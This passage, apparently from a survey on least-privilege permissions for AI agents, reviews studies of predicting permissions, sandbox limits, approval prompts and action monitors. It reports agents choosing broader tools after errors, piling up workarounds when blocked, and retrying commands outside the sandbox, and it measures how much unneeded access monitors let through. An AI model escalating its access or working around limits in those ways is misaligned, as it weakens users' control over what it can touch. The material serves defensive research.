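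Let A(C) be everything the full sandbox C allows, and A(C⁻ᵖ) everything it allows without the permission p. Aletheia classifies p as unnecessary if the code passes the tests after both the run with p and the run without it, and A(C⁻ᵖ) is strictly smaller than A(C). The second condition matters when permissions overlap. If the rules include both an archive and the folder that contains it, removing only the archive's permission leaves the archive accessible, so a successful run is not evidence that access to it is unnecessary.

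*SkillScope* (2026) describes a similar system that removes a step from the agent's instructions, replays the task, and has a language model judge whether the result still meets the user's goal. Removing an instruction also changes what the agent tries to do, so Aletheia's method tests the permission more directly. Its tests are also more reliable than a model's judgment, but someone has to write them for each task.

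Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious rules files in the evaluation and 3 of the 85 harmless ones. Checking a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost 22 cents on average.

These results are less impressive than they look because Shi and colleagues tested every file with the same small task, renaming `calculateTotal`, and one model, GPT-5.5. Renaming a function needs almost nothing beyond the baseline, so nearly any additional permission is unnecessary. The 82 harmless files that passed presumably requested little outside the baseline, or the test would have flagged more of them. Even a rule about publishing a new version, which is essential for a release, would be unnecessary for this task. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and plan to test more tasks and models.

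Aletheia finds excess permissions, but it doesn't produce a minimal set. It removes one permission at a time and restores it before removing the next. In the example with two editing tools, it would therefore classify both as unnecessary, even though an agent with neither would fail. A failed run also doesn't show that a permission was necessary, because the agent may have chosen a bad plan or used up the eight turns that Shi and colleagues allowed it.

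### Android apps, cloud accounts and GitHub workflows

Getting permissions right was already hard for ordinary software. An Android developer chooses permissions from a fixed list for an app with a fixed purpose, and other people can check the choice against the code. Even so, in a 2011 analysis of 940 Android apps, about a third requested permissions they didn't need. Many developers seemed to be trying to follow least privilege, but Android's documentation didn't always make clear which permission an operation required.

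Cloud services divide access much more finely. According to Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, the main platforms had more than 40,000 permissions, and accounts used only 1% of those they held. In Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Risk Report*, the share was 2% of 51,000. Microsoft was selling a product for finding unused permissions. Idle accounts explain part of the gap between permissions held and used, since more than 60% of accounts in the 2023 report hadn't used any permission in 90 days. But programs' accounts used less than 5% of theirs.

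An unused permission may still be necessary. A company might restore a database from backup once in three years, and a 90-day activity record would probably not include the restore. Microsoft recommends reducing permissions to match past activity and granting more on demand, but granting on demand helps only if someone is available to do it when the database fails.

GitHub workflows are jobs that run automatically when a project changes, for example to test new code. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) analysed 447,238 of them and found that 99.8% had more access than they should. This was because GitHub gave every workflow permission to change the project's code by default, and almost no owners turned it off.

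Koishybayev and colleagues treated write access as excessive because they reasoned that testing and releasing software rarely requires changing the code. They didn't remove the permission from each workflow to see what broke, and some workflows do need it, for instance to update a list of changes. The 99.8% mostly measures how many owners kept the default. In February 2023, GitHub (2023) made read-only access the default for new organisations and projects, but existing ones kept their old settings. Defaults such as the wide read access in Codex and Claude Code probably matter as much for agents.

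### What changes with an agent

Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has no app developer to choose its permissions and no fixed program to analyse. Nobody knows which permissions it needs until the user describes the task, and even then the agent writes its program as it goes. A tool can analyse `summary.py` before the run, but not a script that the agent writes ten minutes later, after it finds an error in the data.

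Some designs avoid part of this problem by having the agent first write a complete program for the task, which another tool can then analyse. But this works only if the tools the program calls have clearly defined behaviour. Writing the whole program first also makes the agent less able to change its plan when it finds something unexpected.

Two runs of the same task can also need different permissions. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that when a user asked the agent program OpenClaw for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job in `~/.openclaw/cron/` and sometimes edited a file called `HEARTBEAT.md`. A user who recorded one run and granted only the permissions it used would block the other method. The agent might then switch to the allowed method or give up.

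This kind of variation is common. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes 60,000 runs on a standard set of programming problems, in which repeated attempts began to differ within the first few percent of the generated text. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times each on 19 tasks with simulated tools. On a scale where 1 means identical across runs, the order of tool calls scored 0.87 and the arguments passed to the tools scored 0.69. Those arguments include file names and hosts, so a permission for one file is harder to predict than a permission for a tool. The models were older, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and many of the differences were trivial, such as the format of a date.

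Clear requests reduced the variation. In Yagubyan's experiment, the details scored 0.72 for well-specified tasks and 0.52 for vague ones such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow". The agent's permissions are probably also easier to work out when the user names the data, the output and the source of the exchange rates.

*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) had Claude Code repeat each of 33 programming tasks ten times on two versions of the same code. In a typical group of ten identical runs, the longest used about 2.5 times as much input text as the shortest, and the number of files read varied even more. The agent still passed more than 90% of the hidden tests on average, so it probably didn't need many of the files it opened in the longer runs. This is a good argument for granting access to the whole project directory, which covers nearly all the variation. Permissions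 limited to the files used in one run would often block the next.

Because of this variation, we have to define "sufficient" for an agent in terms of probability. Let q(S) be the chance that the agent completes the task with the set of permissions S. A user might call S sufficient if q(S) is at least 0.95, and a user who accepts 0.8 may get a smaller minimal set.

Testing permissions by removing them takes many more runs when the agent's results vary from run to run. Suppose an agent fails one run in ten even with all the access it needs. If the user removes 20 unnecessary permissions one at a time and runs the task once for each, about two runs will fail by chance, and the user will wrongly keep those permissions. Wrongly removing a permission the agent needs is harder to catch. If the agent needs a permission in only one run out of ten, the user has to repeat the task 29 times without it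 to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure caused by its absence.

The minimal permissions also change with the task. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub with a common kind of access token. The token lets it use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project the user can reach. To summarise the open bug reports of one project, the assistant needs only two read-only tools in that project. But if the user next asks it to fix a failing build, it has to change code, and the task after that may involve another project. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that no fixed set of permissions can provide least privilege for a general-purpose agent, because a set that is sufficient for all its tasks is too large for most of them.

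Someone therefore has to find a new set of permissions for each task, either by predicting it from the user's request or by starting with little access and adding more when a run fails. Permissions should also shrink when the next task needs fewer of them. In Christodorescu and colleagues' GitLab example, the user next asks for a summary of the same issue, so the agent no longer needs permission to write. Clearing the agent's memory and working out the permissions again would be safe, but the agent would lose everything it had learned from the first task.

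## How well permissions are predicted, and what tight limits cost

A person or program that chooses an agent's permissions before a task can grant one the task doesn't need (an over-grant), leave out one it does need (an under-grant), or do both. The over-grant rate is the share of tasks with at least one over-grant, and the under-grant rate is the share with at least one under-grant.

Suppose the sales report needs permission to read `~/sales`, write in `~/sales-report` and contact `rates.example.org`, and nothing else.

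| Permissions given | Over-grant? | Under-grant? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Yes |
| Everything the user's account allows | Yes | No |
| Read `~/sales`, write in `~/sales-report`, read `~/.ssh` | Yes | Yes |
| Read `~/sales`, write in `~/sales-report`, contact `rates.example.org` | No | No |

The over-grant and under-grant rates mean little separately. A program that never grants any permissions has an over-grant rate of 0% but is useless, as is one that gets an under-grant rate of 0% by always granting everything. The permission set that includes `~/.ssh` contains both kinds of mistake, because the agent can read the login keys but can't fetch the exchange rates. Making that set larger or smaller would fix only one of them.

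Both rates count whole tasks, so a decent predictor can look bad. If a program decides on 15 permissions per task and gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it still makes at least one mistake on 26% of tasks.

### Predicting permissions from a task description

*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can work out file permissions before a task starts. Its benchmark, AuthBench, has 120 terminal tasks. A model gets the instruction and the environment, then writes a policy listing which files the agent may read, write or execute. People reviewed the correct permissions for each task, and test programs check whether the agent can finish the task and whether an attack succeeds.

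Leading models often wrote policies that left out permissions the task needed and, in the same policy, included others that were sensitive or unused. More reasoning only made each model more consistent in its own errors. Some models settled on broad policies that exposed sensitive files, and others on tight policies that broke the task.

Yan and colleagues think predicting permissions is hard because a single answer has to include every necessary permission and reject every unnecessary one. They split the work into two steps: the model first simulates the task and lists every permission it might need, then checks whether each one has a basis in the task and whether it is sensitive. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% with models that tended to grant too little, and attacks succeeded less often with every model. A person choosing permissions by hand could work in the same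 order, since it's easier to judge a permission on a list than to notice a missing one.

A low over-grant rate can still expose many files. On a disk with a million private files, a 1% rate would expose 10,000. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes a document search system whose policy permits 259 of 2,520 possible information flows. When models wrote the access labels, the system released between 9 and 64 of the 2,261 flows that the policy denied (at most 2.8%) and refused between 26 and 100 of the 259 flows that the policy permitted (10% to 39%).

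### Predicting office permissions

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured both rates on office tasks. A language model generated 600 tasks for an invented company with six departments. Each task is labeled with the fewest permissions it needs, chosen from 15 such as reading a database, sending email outside the company and making web requests. An independent expert agreed with nearly all the labels.

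Noyan trained a classifier on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. The classifier is a version of RoBERTa-large with 355 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and training took about 14 minutes on one graphics card. Noyan compared it with a simple statistical method based on word frequencies and with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small general-purpose model from 2025 that received the list of permissions and six examples.

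The classifier and Haiku each gave a confidence between 0 and 1 for every permission. The main setting required a confidence of at least 0.7 to grant the agent the riskiest permissions, 0.5 for the middle group and 0.3 for the least risky.

| | Word frequencies | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-grant rate | 33% | 42% | 23% |
| Under-grant rate | 43% | 11% | 21% |
| Average weight of unneeded permissions per task | 0.95 | 1.12 | 0.63 |

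The last row weights each permission from 1 to 3 by risk, so granting all 15 would total 31 before subtracting the weights of the ones the task needs.

Noyan prefers the classifier as a security check, because an under-grant gives an attacker nothing to use. But with a 21% under-grant rate, about one task in five would fail or need someone to add a permission. Haiku would interrupt people about half as often but grant more unneeded access.

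Changing the thresholds mostly reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. With the most generous thresholds, the classifier's under-grant rate fell to 16%, but its over-grant rate rose to 41%. With a threshold of 0.8 for every permission, the under-grant rate rose to 27%. Before the experiment, Noyan decided that a system fit for blocking real tasks should have an under-grant rate below 10% and a precision of at least 0.90. Precision here is the share of granted permissions that the task needed, averaged over the 15 permissions. Neither model met both conditions at any setting.

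At the setting Noyan recommends, permission to read the database accounted for a quarter of the classifier's over-grants. This permission covers both harmless and sensitive records, so Noyan expects splitting it to help more than using a larger model. Under-grants were harder to fix because they were spread almost evenly over 12 permissions.

Even imperfect predictions removed most of the excess access. The classifier combined with a fixed limit for each department removed 84.4% of risk-weighted access, compared with giving every task all 15 permissions. The department limits alone removed 27.9%. These percentages include needed permissions that the system wrongly removed, so they somewhat overstate its performance.

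With 100 test tasks, the 21% rate has a margin of error of about eight points either way. The training and test tasks came from the same six departments, and no task description contained an attack. A prompt injection that changes the description could make the classifier grant too much access.

The predictor also only has to choose from 15 office permissions, so it can't leave out a necessary file path, such as the folder that holds Python's libraries. Predicting file access is probably harder, although a default such as Codex's `:minimal` setting makes it somewhat easier.

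Another approach is to make permissions as narrow as the request. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, in *PAuth*, point out that current systems usually authorise a general operation, such as transferring money, when the user's task implies only a specific one, such as transferring $100 to Bob. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that dividing a task into such narrow permissions can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may include more than the user intended. This approach works best when the request contains all the details, which a request for a sales report doesn't.

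### Access left open by existing protections

Some systems check each action when the agent proposes it. Sharma and colleagues used Ajar and its harm weights to test five of them.

Ajar uses 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office work that includes a correct solution for each task. It replays a solution up to some point, proposes a next action, and records whether the protection allows it. The proposed action is either the real next step or one the task doesn't need, such as reading the wrong file, changing a payment to the wrong amount, or carrying out a planted instruction. For four of the five systems, the tests involve no agent, so a protection gets no credit for attacks that a model would have ignored.

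The measure of over-granting is leakage:

leakage = (weight of the unneeded actions allowed) / (weight of all unneeded actions proposed)

Suppose the unneeded actions are two file reads, with a weight of 1 each, and a payment, with a weight of 27. A protection that allows only the reads has a leakage of 2/29, or 7%, while one that allows only the payment has a leakage of 27/29, or 93%.

Ajar also measures sufficiency, the share of required actions that the protection allows, averaged over the tasks. Sharma and colleagues then had agents do the 97 tasks with and without each protection. In these results, Claude Sonnet 5 made the decisions or wrote the rules for every protection.

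| Protection | Leakage | Sufficiency | Tasks finished without it | Tasks finished with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 96% | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70% | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 72% | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | Not measured | 92.4% | 89.0% |

Progent and AC4A leave almost the same amount of unneeded access open, but agents finished 87.6% of the tasks with Progent and only 50.5% with AC4A. A list of allowed actions derived from the known solutions had a leakage of 0.2% and a sufficiency of 91%. That kind of list isn't available for a new task, but it shows that letting the tasks work doesn't require leaving as much unneeded access open as these systems do.

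Progent has a model write rules for each task about which tools the agent may use and with which arguments. A program then checks every action against these rules. In one example, the agent had to raise a rent payment to 1,200. Progent allowed this change, but it also allowed changing the rent to 0 or 0.01. CaMeL, which tracks where data came from, refused all three changes, including the correct one.

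Progent also updates its rules as results arrive. When Sharma and colleagues turned this off, leakage rose from 10.3% to 16.1%, while sufficiency barely changed. Narrowing permissions during a task can therefore remove access without blocking more of the work. However, Progent sometimes allowed a legitimate action at one point in a task and refused it at another.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a model decides on each action without asking the user. Its leakage was nearly as high as the 36% for a list of the right tool names with no limits on their arguments, but it lowered task completion by only 3.4 points.

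Lower leakage alone doesn't show that a set of rules is better. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote AC4A's rules, leakage fell from 11.1% to 9.0%, but sufficiency also fell from 72% to 61%, and the share of finished tasks fell to 39.2%.

The order of the first four systems in the table isn't reliable. Three identical runs of AC4A gave leakage between 9.6% and 13.6%, because the model wrote somewhat different rules each time. Also, AgentDojo's checks confirm only 27% of Ajar's labels of actions as needed or unneeded, and the rest depend on Ajar's rules.

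### Whether agents choose narrower tools

Over-grants would matter less if agents used only the access they needed. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 544 simulated tasks. For each task, an agent had three tools with narrow access and three with broader access, and any of the six could do the job. For example, an agent asked about a calendar entry could use a tool that reads only the calendar or one that can also open email and files. Two models and then human reviewers checked that the narrow tools were sufficient.

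Narrow tools sometimes returned a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a failed connection. The agent had up to five turns. Yang and colleagues counted a task as over-privileged if the agent used a broader tool before trying every suitable narrow one.

Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for LLaMA-3.1-8B, both small models. It was below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. All of these models are at least several months old, and newer ones may do better.

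GPT-5.2 chose broader tools more often after errors. It chose one immediately in 5 of the 544 tasks, in 13 after one narrow tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed. A person might do the same after two failures, so not all of this is bad judgement. But it is risky for an agent in a sandbox, where being refused access to a file or host also looks like an error.

Agents may not know which of their tools has broader access. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 544 tasks with eight models and added each tool's level of access to its description. This lowered the share of over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant information in the same format didn't help. With most models, though, the label mainly delayed the choice of a broader tool until the agent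 had tried all the narrow ones.

Combining the labels with an instruction to use the least access worked better. In the best case, the share of tasks that an agent finished without using any broader tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. This takes little effort, but in nearly half the tasks the agent still failed or used broader access than necessary.

### Training agents to use less access

Training can also change an agent's choices. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on 1,500 generated tasks that involved a terminal and external tools. The tasks included fixing code, recovering from errors, and ignoring planted instructions.

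A program outside the model gives each action six scores from 0 to 1. They cover changing data, running code, contacting outside services, reading secrets, affecting many things at once, and leaving lasting effects. Let z be the highest value that each score reached during the task, and z_req the highest value the task needs. The excess is

Δ = max(z − z_req, 0)

for each score separately. If a user asks an agent only to read a bug report and suggest a fix, the task needs no changes to files, so an edit would give a positive excess for changing data. Finishing the task and collecting the required evidence raise the model's reward, while excess access lowers it. An action that the sandbox blocks also lowers the reward, because the model still attempted it.

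Tu and Tu compared the trained and untrained models on 500 new tasks, with several attempts at each. They counted an attempt as safe if the agent finished the task correctly without using more access than the task needed.

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Finished safely | 64.4% | 98.5% |
| Finished with excess access | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| All finished attempts | 68.9% | 99.3% |

Most of the 34-point gain in safe attempts came from finishing more tasks. Excess access fell by less than four points, because the untrained model rarely finished a task with too much access. A common danger with this kind of training is that the model becomes safer by refusing to work, but that didn't happen here. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether agents respect an organisation's access rules, also concludes that training has to reduce failures on authorised requests.

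The training carried over poorly to different tools. On Yang and colleagues' 544 tasks, the over-privileged rate was 45.2% before training and 45.0% after. Tu and Tu then trained the model on 400 more tasks, half of them written to resemble those tasks. The rate fell to 38.1%, and to 26.7% when the prompt also told the model to prefer less access. The main results come from the best of three training runs, and the other two were about 11 points worse on a smaller test.

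So an agent can learn to use less access, at least for familiar kinds of work. A user still can't tell whether a new task is familiar enough. Tu and Tu recommend keeping sandboxes and permission checks around the trained model.

### The cost of enforcing limits

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much limits hinder agents in practice. They ran 12 agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks such as compiling a program or setting up a server. Each agent was a model in a harness, such as GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex or Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. Each did every task three times under each of three settings.

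| Setting | Administrator rights | Where the agent can write | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Yes | Anywhere | Any host |
| Ordinary user | No | Wherever an ordinary account can | Any host |
| Strict | No, with further safeguards against regaining them | Working folders, temporary folders and the harness's own folders | 205 listed hosts |

The operating system and a proxy enforced the limits. Agents learned of a limit only when they got an ordinary error, such as a refused connection or a message that a folder was read-only. They could still read files everywhere, so the test doesn't cover the limits on reading that would protect saved keys.

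Under the strict setting, all 12 agents finished fewer tasks and cost more to run, but GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5 did so in different ways. The costs are for one pass through all 89 tasks.

| Agent | Result | Open | Ordinary user | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | Tasks solved | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| | Cost | $13.28 | $14.25 | $15.41 |
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | Tasks solved | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% |
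| | Cost | $46.20 | $81.59 | $123.49 |

Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 points, but its cost rose by 167%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 points, and its cost rose by 21%. With only three attempts per task, small differences between agents don't mean much, and neither does Grok 4.5's slightly better result under the strict setting than as an ordinary user.

Some of the loss was unavoidable, because seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the strict setting. Six required the agent to put files in folders that the setting made read-only. The seventh needed a file from Hugging Face, which wasn't on the list of allowed hosts. Davidovich and colleagues confirmed that the other 82 tasks were possible by finding a solution to each within the limits.

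| Outcome on the 82 possible tasks | Open | Ordinary user | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Losing administrator rights accounts for 5.6 points of the 7.4-point difference between the open and strict settings. The file and network limits, together with the extra safeguards, account for the other 1.8. The experiment didn't test file and network limits separately, so it can't show how many points are due to each.

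This makes the results more encouraging for someone running an agent on a laptop. Such an agent normally runs under an ordinary account, so the fairer comparison is between 66.9% and 65.1%. The extra cost is harder to dismiss, because Grok 4.5's bill rose by about half between those two settings.

### How agents fail under tight limits

When a limit blocked the agents, they rarely gave up and more often kept looking for a way around it until they ran out of time or produced something wrong. In about a third of the strict runs that Davidovich and colleagues could check completely, the agent hit at least one limit. Network limits were the most common. Agents that hit them averaged 10.5 blocked requests per run, while agents that hit a limit on administrator rights averaged 1.4 blocked actions of that kind.

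To see where the extra cost came from, Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks under the open and strict settings. In the first task, building the compiler CompCert, the agent succeeded in 84% of runs under both settings, but the median cost was 2.9 times as high under the strict one. In the second, involving the machine-learning program Caffe, the strict setting reduced success from 90% to 29% and tripled the median cost. Almost all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as compiling a set of tools from source when the agent couldn't install them normally.

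A workaround can also produce the right result but leave a problem that nobody notices at first. In one task, agents had to install a statistics program and calculate some averages. Under the strict setting, they nearly always got the averages right, but they installed the program where only their own script could find it, so the test failed when it opened a new session. A user could likewise find that the agent's script works during the run but not the next day.

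In another task, agents correctly built the database program SQLite in a folder they could write to, but every run failed because the original test checked only the usual system location. After Davidovich and colleagues corrected the test, 80.6% of the runs passed. A faulty test like this would also mislead anyone who looks for minimal permissions by removing them one at a time.

The effect of the strict limits was easy to predict from whether the benchmark's own solution to a task still worked under them. On the 50 tasks where it did, agents succeeded 73.8% of the time without limits and 71.8% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. On the 32 tasks that needed a different solution, success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and the average cost was 2.6 times as high. The two groups were about equally difficult without limits.

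### Whether tight limits are affordable

The argument for narrow grants assumes that someone can find a smaller set of permissions and that the drawbacks of enforcing it are acceptable. For most tasks, they seem to be. The limits have almost no drawbacks when the usual way of doing a task fits within them, as it does for the sales report once the user has installed Python and saved the exchange rates.

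The assumption is weaker for tasks that install system software or download from unexpected places. On those tasks, the agent may spend far more and still fail. The extra spending can still be small in absolute terms. GPT-5.6 Luna's total cost divided by the number of tasks it solved rose from about 21 cents under the open setting to 32 cents under the strict one, and Grok 4.5's rose from about 63 cents to $1.85. A user who would otherwise risk a home directory may find either increase acceptable. Failed tasks could cost more, because a person has to notice the failure and redo the work.

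The strict setting also wasn't tailored to any particular task. Its 205 hosts include `github.com` and all of Amazon's cloud addresses, where strangers can store data, so data could still leak by many routes. Davidovich and colleagues also deliberately left out 21 hosts that the benchmark's own solutions use, to avoid fitting the list to the tasks. A user who knows the task could allow fewer hosts and still include the right ones, which should make the limits safer and less likely to stop the agent from finishing the task.

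Finding that better set is still the weaker half of the assumption. Noyan's classifier withheld something necessary in about one in five office tasks, and the models in AuthBench often left out files the task needed and granted access to others it didn't. Parkinson and colleagues say the usual result is a choice between broad permissions that expose too much and narrow ones that lead to frequent requests for more.

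The user can avoid some of those requests by installing packages and downloading files before the agent starts, as with the exchange rates. This would often have removed the obstacle in the 32 tasks that needed a different solution, because the agents got stuck mainly on installs and downloads. But the user has to know what to prepare, and with an unfamiliar task that may only become clear when the agent reports an error.

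## Asking for more access during a task

A user can start the agent with very little access and add more when something fails, instead of working out everything the task needs in advance. A missing permission then leads to a request for access instead of ending the task. For example, Noyan's classifier often withheld access the task needed, which matters much less if someone is there to grant it. But this only protects the user if the person answering the requests sometimes refuses them.

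### From a refusal to a grant

Suppose the sales agent works offline with saved exchange rates and finds a sale in Thai baht, a currency the saved file doesn't include.

1. `summary.py` tries to contact `rates.example.org`, and the sandbox refuses the connection.
2. The harness sends the error to the model, which works out that the script needs the host.
3. The agent asks for access to the host and explains why.
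4. The user, or a program acting for the user, approves or refuses the request.
5. If the answer is yes, the harness adds the host to the list and the agent runs the script again.

The second step can fail because a refusal often looks like any other error. Davidovich and colleagues tested agents that often spent a lot of time and money on workarounds, but those agents had nobody to ask for more access.

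In the code editor Zed, the editor's own agent must give a reason when it asks to go beyond its sandbox. The permission prompt shows the reason, and Zed's documentation advises users to refuse an overly broad request and ask for a smaller one. But an agent misled by a customer's comment may give a misleading reason. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend building the explanation from facts that the permission system itself holds, such as the user's task and the exact access requested.

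In Zed, a grant can apply once, for the rest of the conversation, or always. The agent may run `summary.py` ten times while it corrects the charts, so approving each run separately could mean ten prompts for the same host. A grant for the conversation suits the sales report best. Zed saves an "always" grant in its settings file, so it also applies to later tasks unrelated to exchange rates.

Sometimes the user can't choose a narrow grant. On Windows, Zed's sandbox can't limit network access to particular hosts, so an agent that needs one host has to request access to the whole internet.

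### Retries outside the sandbox

Claude Code can also retry a refused command outside its sandbox. According to Anthropic, the model does this with the `dangerouslyDisableSandbox` parameter, which sends the request through the normal permission process.

Running a command outside the sandbox grants far more access than the command needs. If the user lets `python3 summary.py` run outside the sandbox to fetch one exchange rate, the script can also read every file in the account and contact any host. A malicious charting library that the script loads can do the same.

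If the user has forbidden these retries by setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false`, the agent may have to stop and report that it can't get the baht rate. The user can then add the host.

In Codex, `--ask-for-approval never` prevents such retries, but it is only safe with a sandbox, because it also works in full access mode, where nothing stops the agent. OpenAI also documents a `granular` approval policy, which can automatically reject requests to leave the sandbox but still ask the user about other requests.

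### How reasonable grants add up

Suppose the user runs the sales report every month and answers each request with a permanent grant.

| Month | Problem | Permanent grant |
|---|---|---|
| January | The saved rates don't include baht | Contact `rates.example.org` |
| February | The charts need a newer library | Contact the Python package registry |
| March | A customer's discount looks wrong | Read `~/Documents/contracts` |
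| April | The report template has moved | Contact `github.com` |
| May | The agent keeps asking about small scripts | Run any command that starts with `python` |

Each grant solves a real problem, but by June an agent that reads customers' comments can also read the company's contracts and upload them to a site where anyone can have an account. The user was never asked to approve this combination, which Willison calls the lethal trifecta. The May grant is even worse, because in Claude Code it would also cover retries outside the sandbox, so any Python script could leave the sandbox without the user noticing.

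According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026. 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which allow nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of staff let Codex run any command beginning with `python` outside the sandbox. One person's settings always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts a second Codex agent with no sandbox or approvals.

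Grants that expire when the session ends prevent most of this accumulation of access. For permanent grants, the user has to review the saved list from time to time and delete what the current task doesn't need.

### Whether people read approval prompts

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because a perfectly careful user would approve 97 of 100 requests if 97 were harmless.

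Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers, who believed they were joining an ordinary coding study. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, the tendency to pay less attention as prompts pile up.

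The testers knew they were being evaluated and were working in a test environment, so they had little to lose. People may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these prompts. Still, people would have to be far more careful than the testers to turn 13.6% into good protection.

Users are more selective about plans than about permission prompts, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. A plan is written in ordinary language and comes up once, while a permission prompt may show a long shell command and be one of dozens that day.

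Even people who check an agent's code carefully may not check its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share among the other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

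The 61% sounds worse than it is because it includes developers who approved only one of the seven types of action. The share of all developers who approved each type ranged from 36% for using the internet or connected tools to 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files. Even 21% is high, though, because those files can include login keys.

Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both how many problems they heard of and how many requests they approved. The survey can't show what caused the gap. Developers who looked at the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve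 destructive commands and three of the other riskier types of action without close review.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one description of how they handled requests.

| Answer | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
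| Skim requests | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check writing, deletion and extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |

People probably overstate how careful they are, so the first figure is likely too high. The last figure is more encouraging, since it makes sense to save attention for the requests that can do the most damage. One interviewee complained that reading every request defeats the purpose of a fast agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

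Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference. After a user has approved 20 requests to contact new hosts, a harness might offer to approve future ones automatically, but the user may have approved the last 15 without reading them. A permanent grant would then be based on approvals the user gave out of tiredness and habit.

### When users write the rules in advance

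Users could avoid some of this by deciding what to allow before the agent starts, when they aren't in a hurry. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent handled email and an airport trip. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary and 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

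The first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | Model allowed some | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
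| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Approval rate when asked about unrequested actions | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least, mainly because they rarely decided in advance what to allow or block. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the actions they were asked about. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

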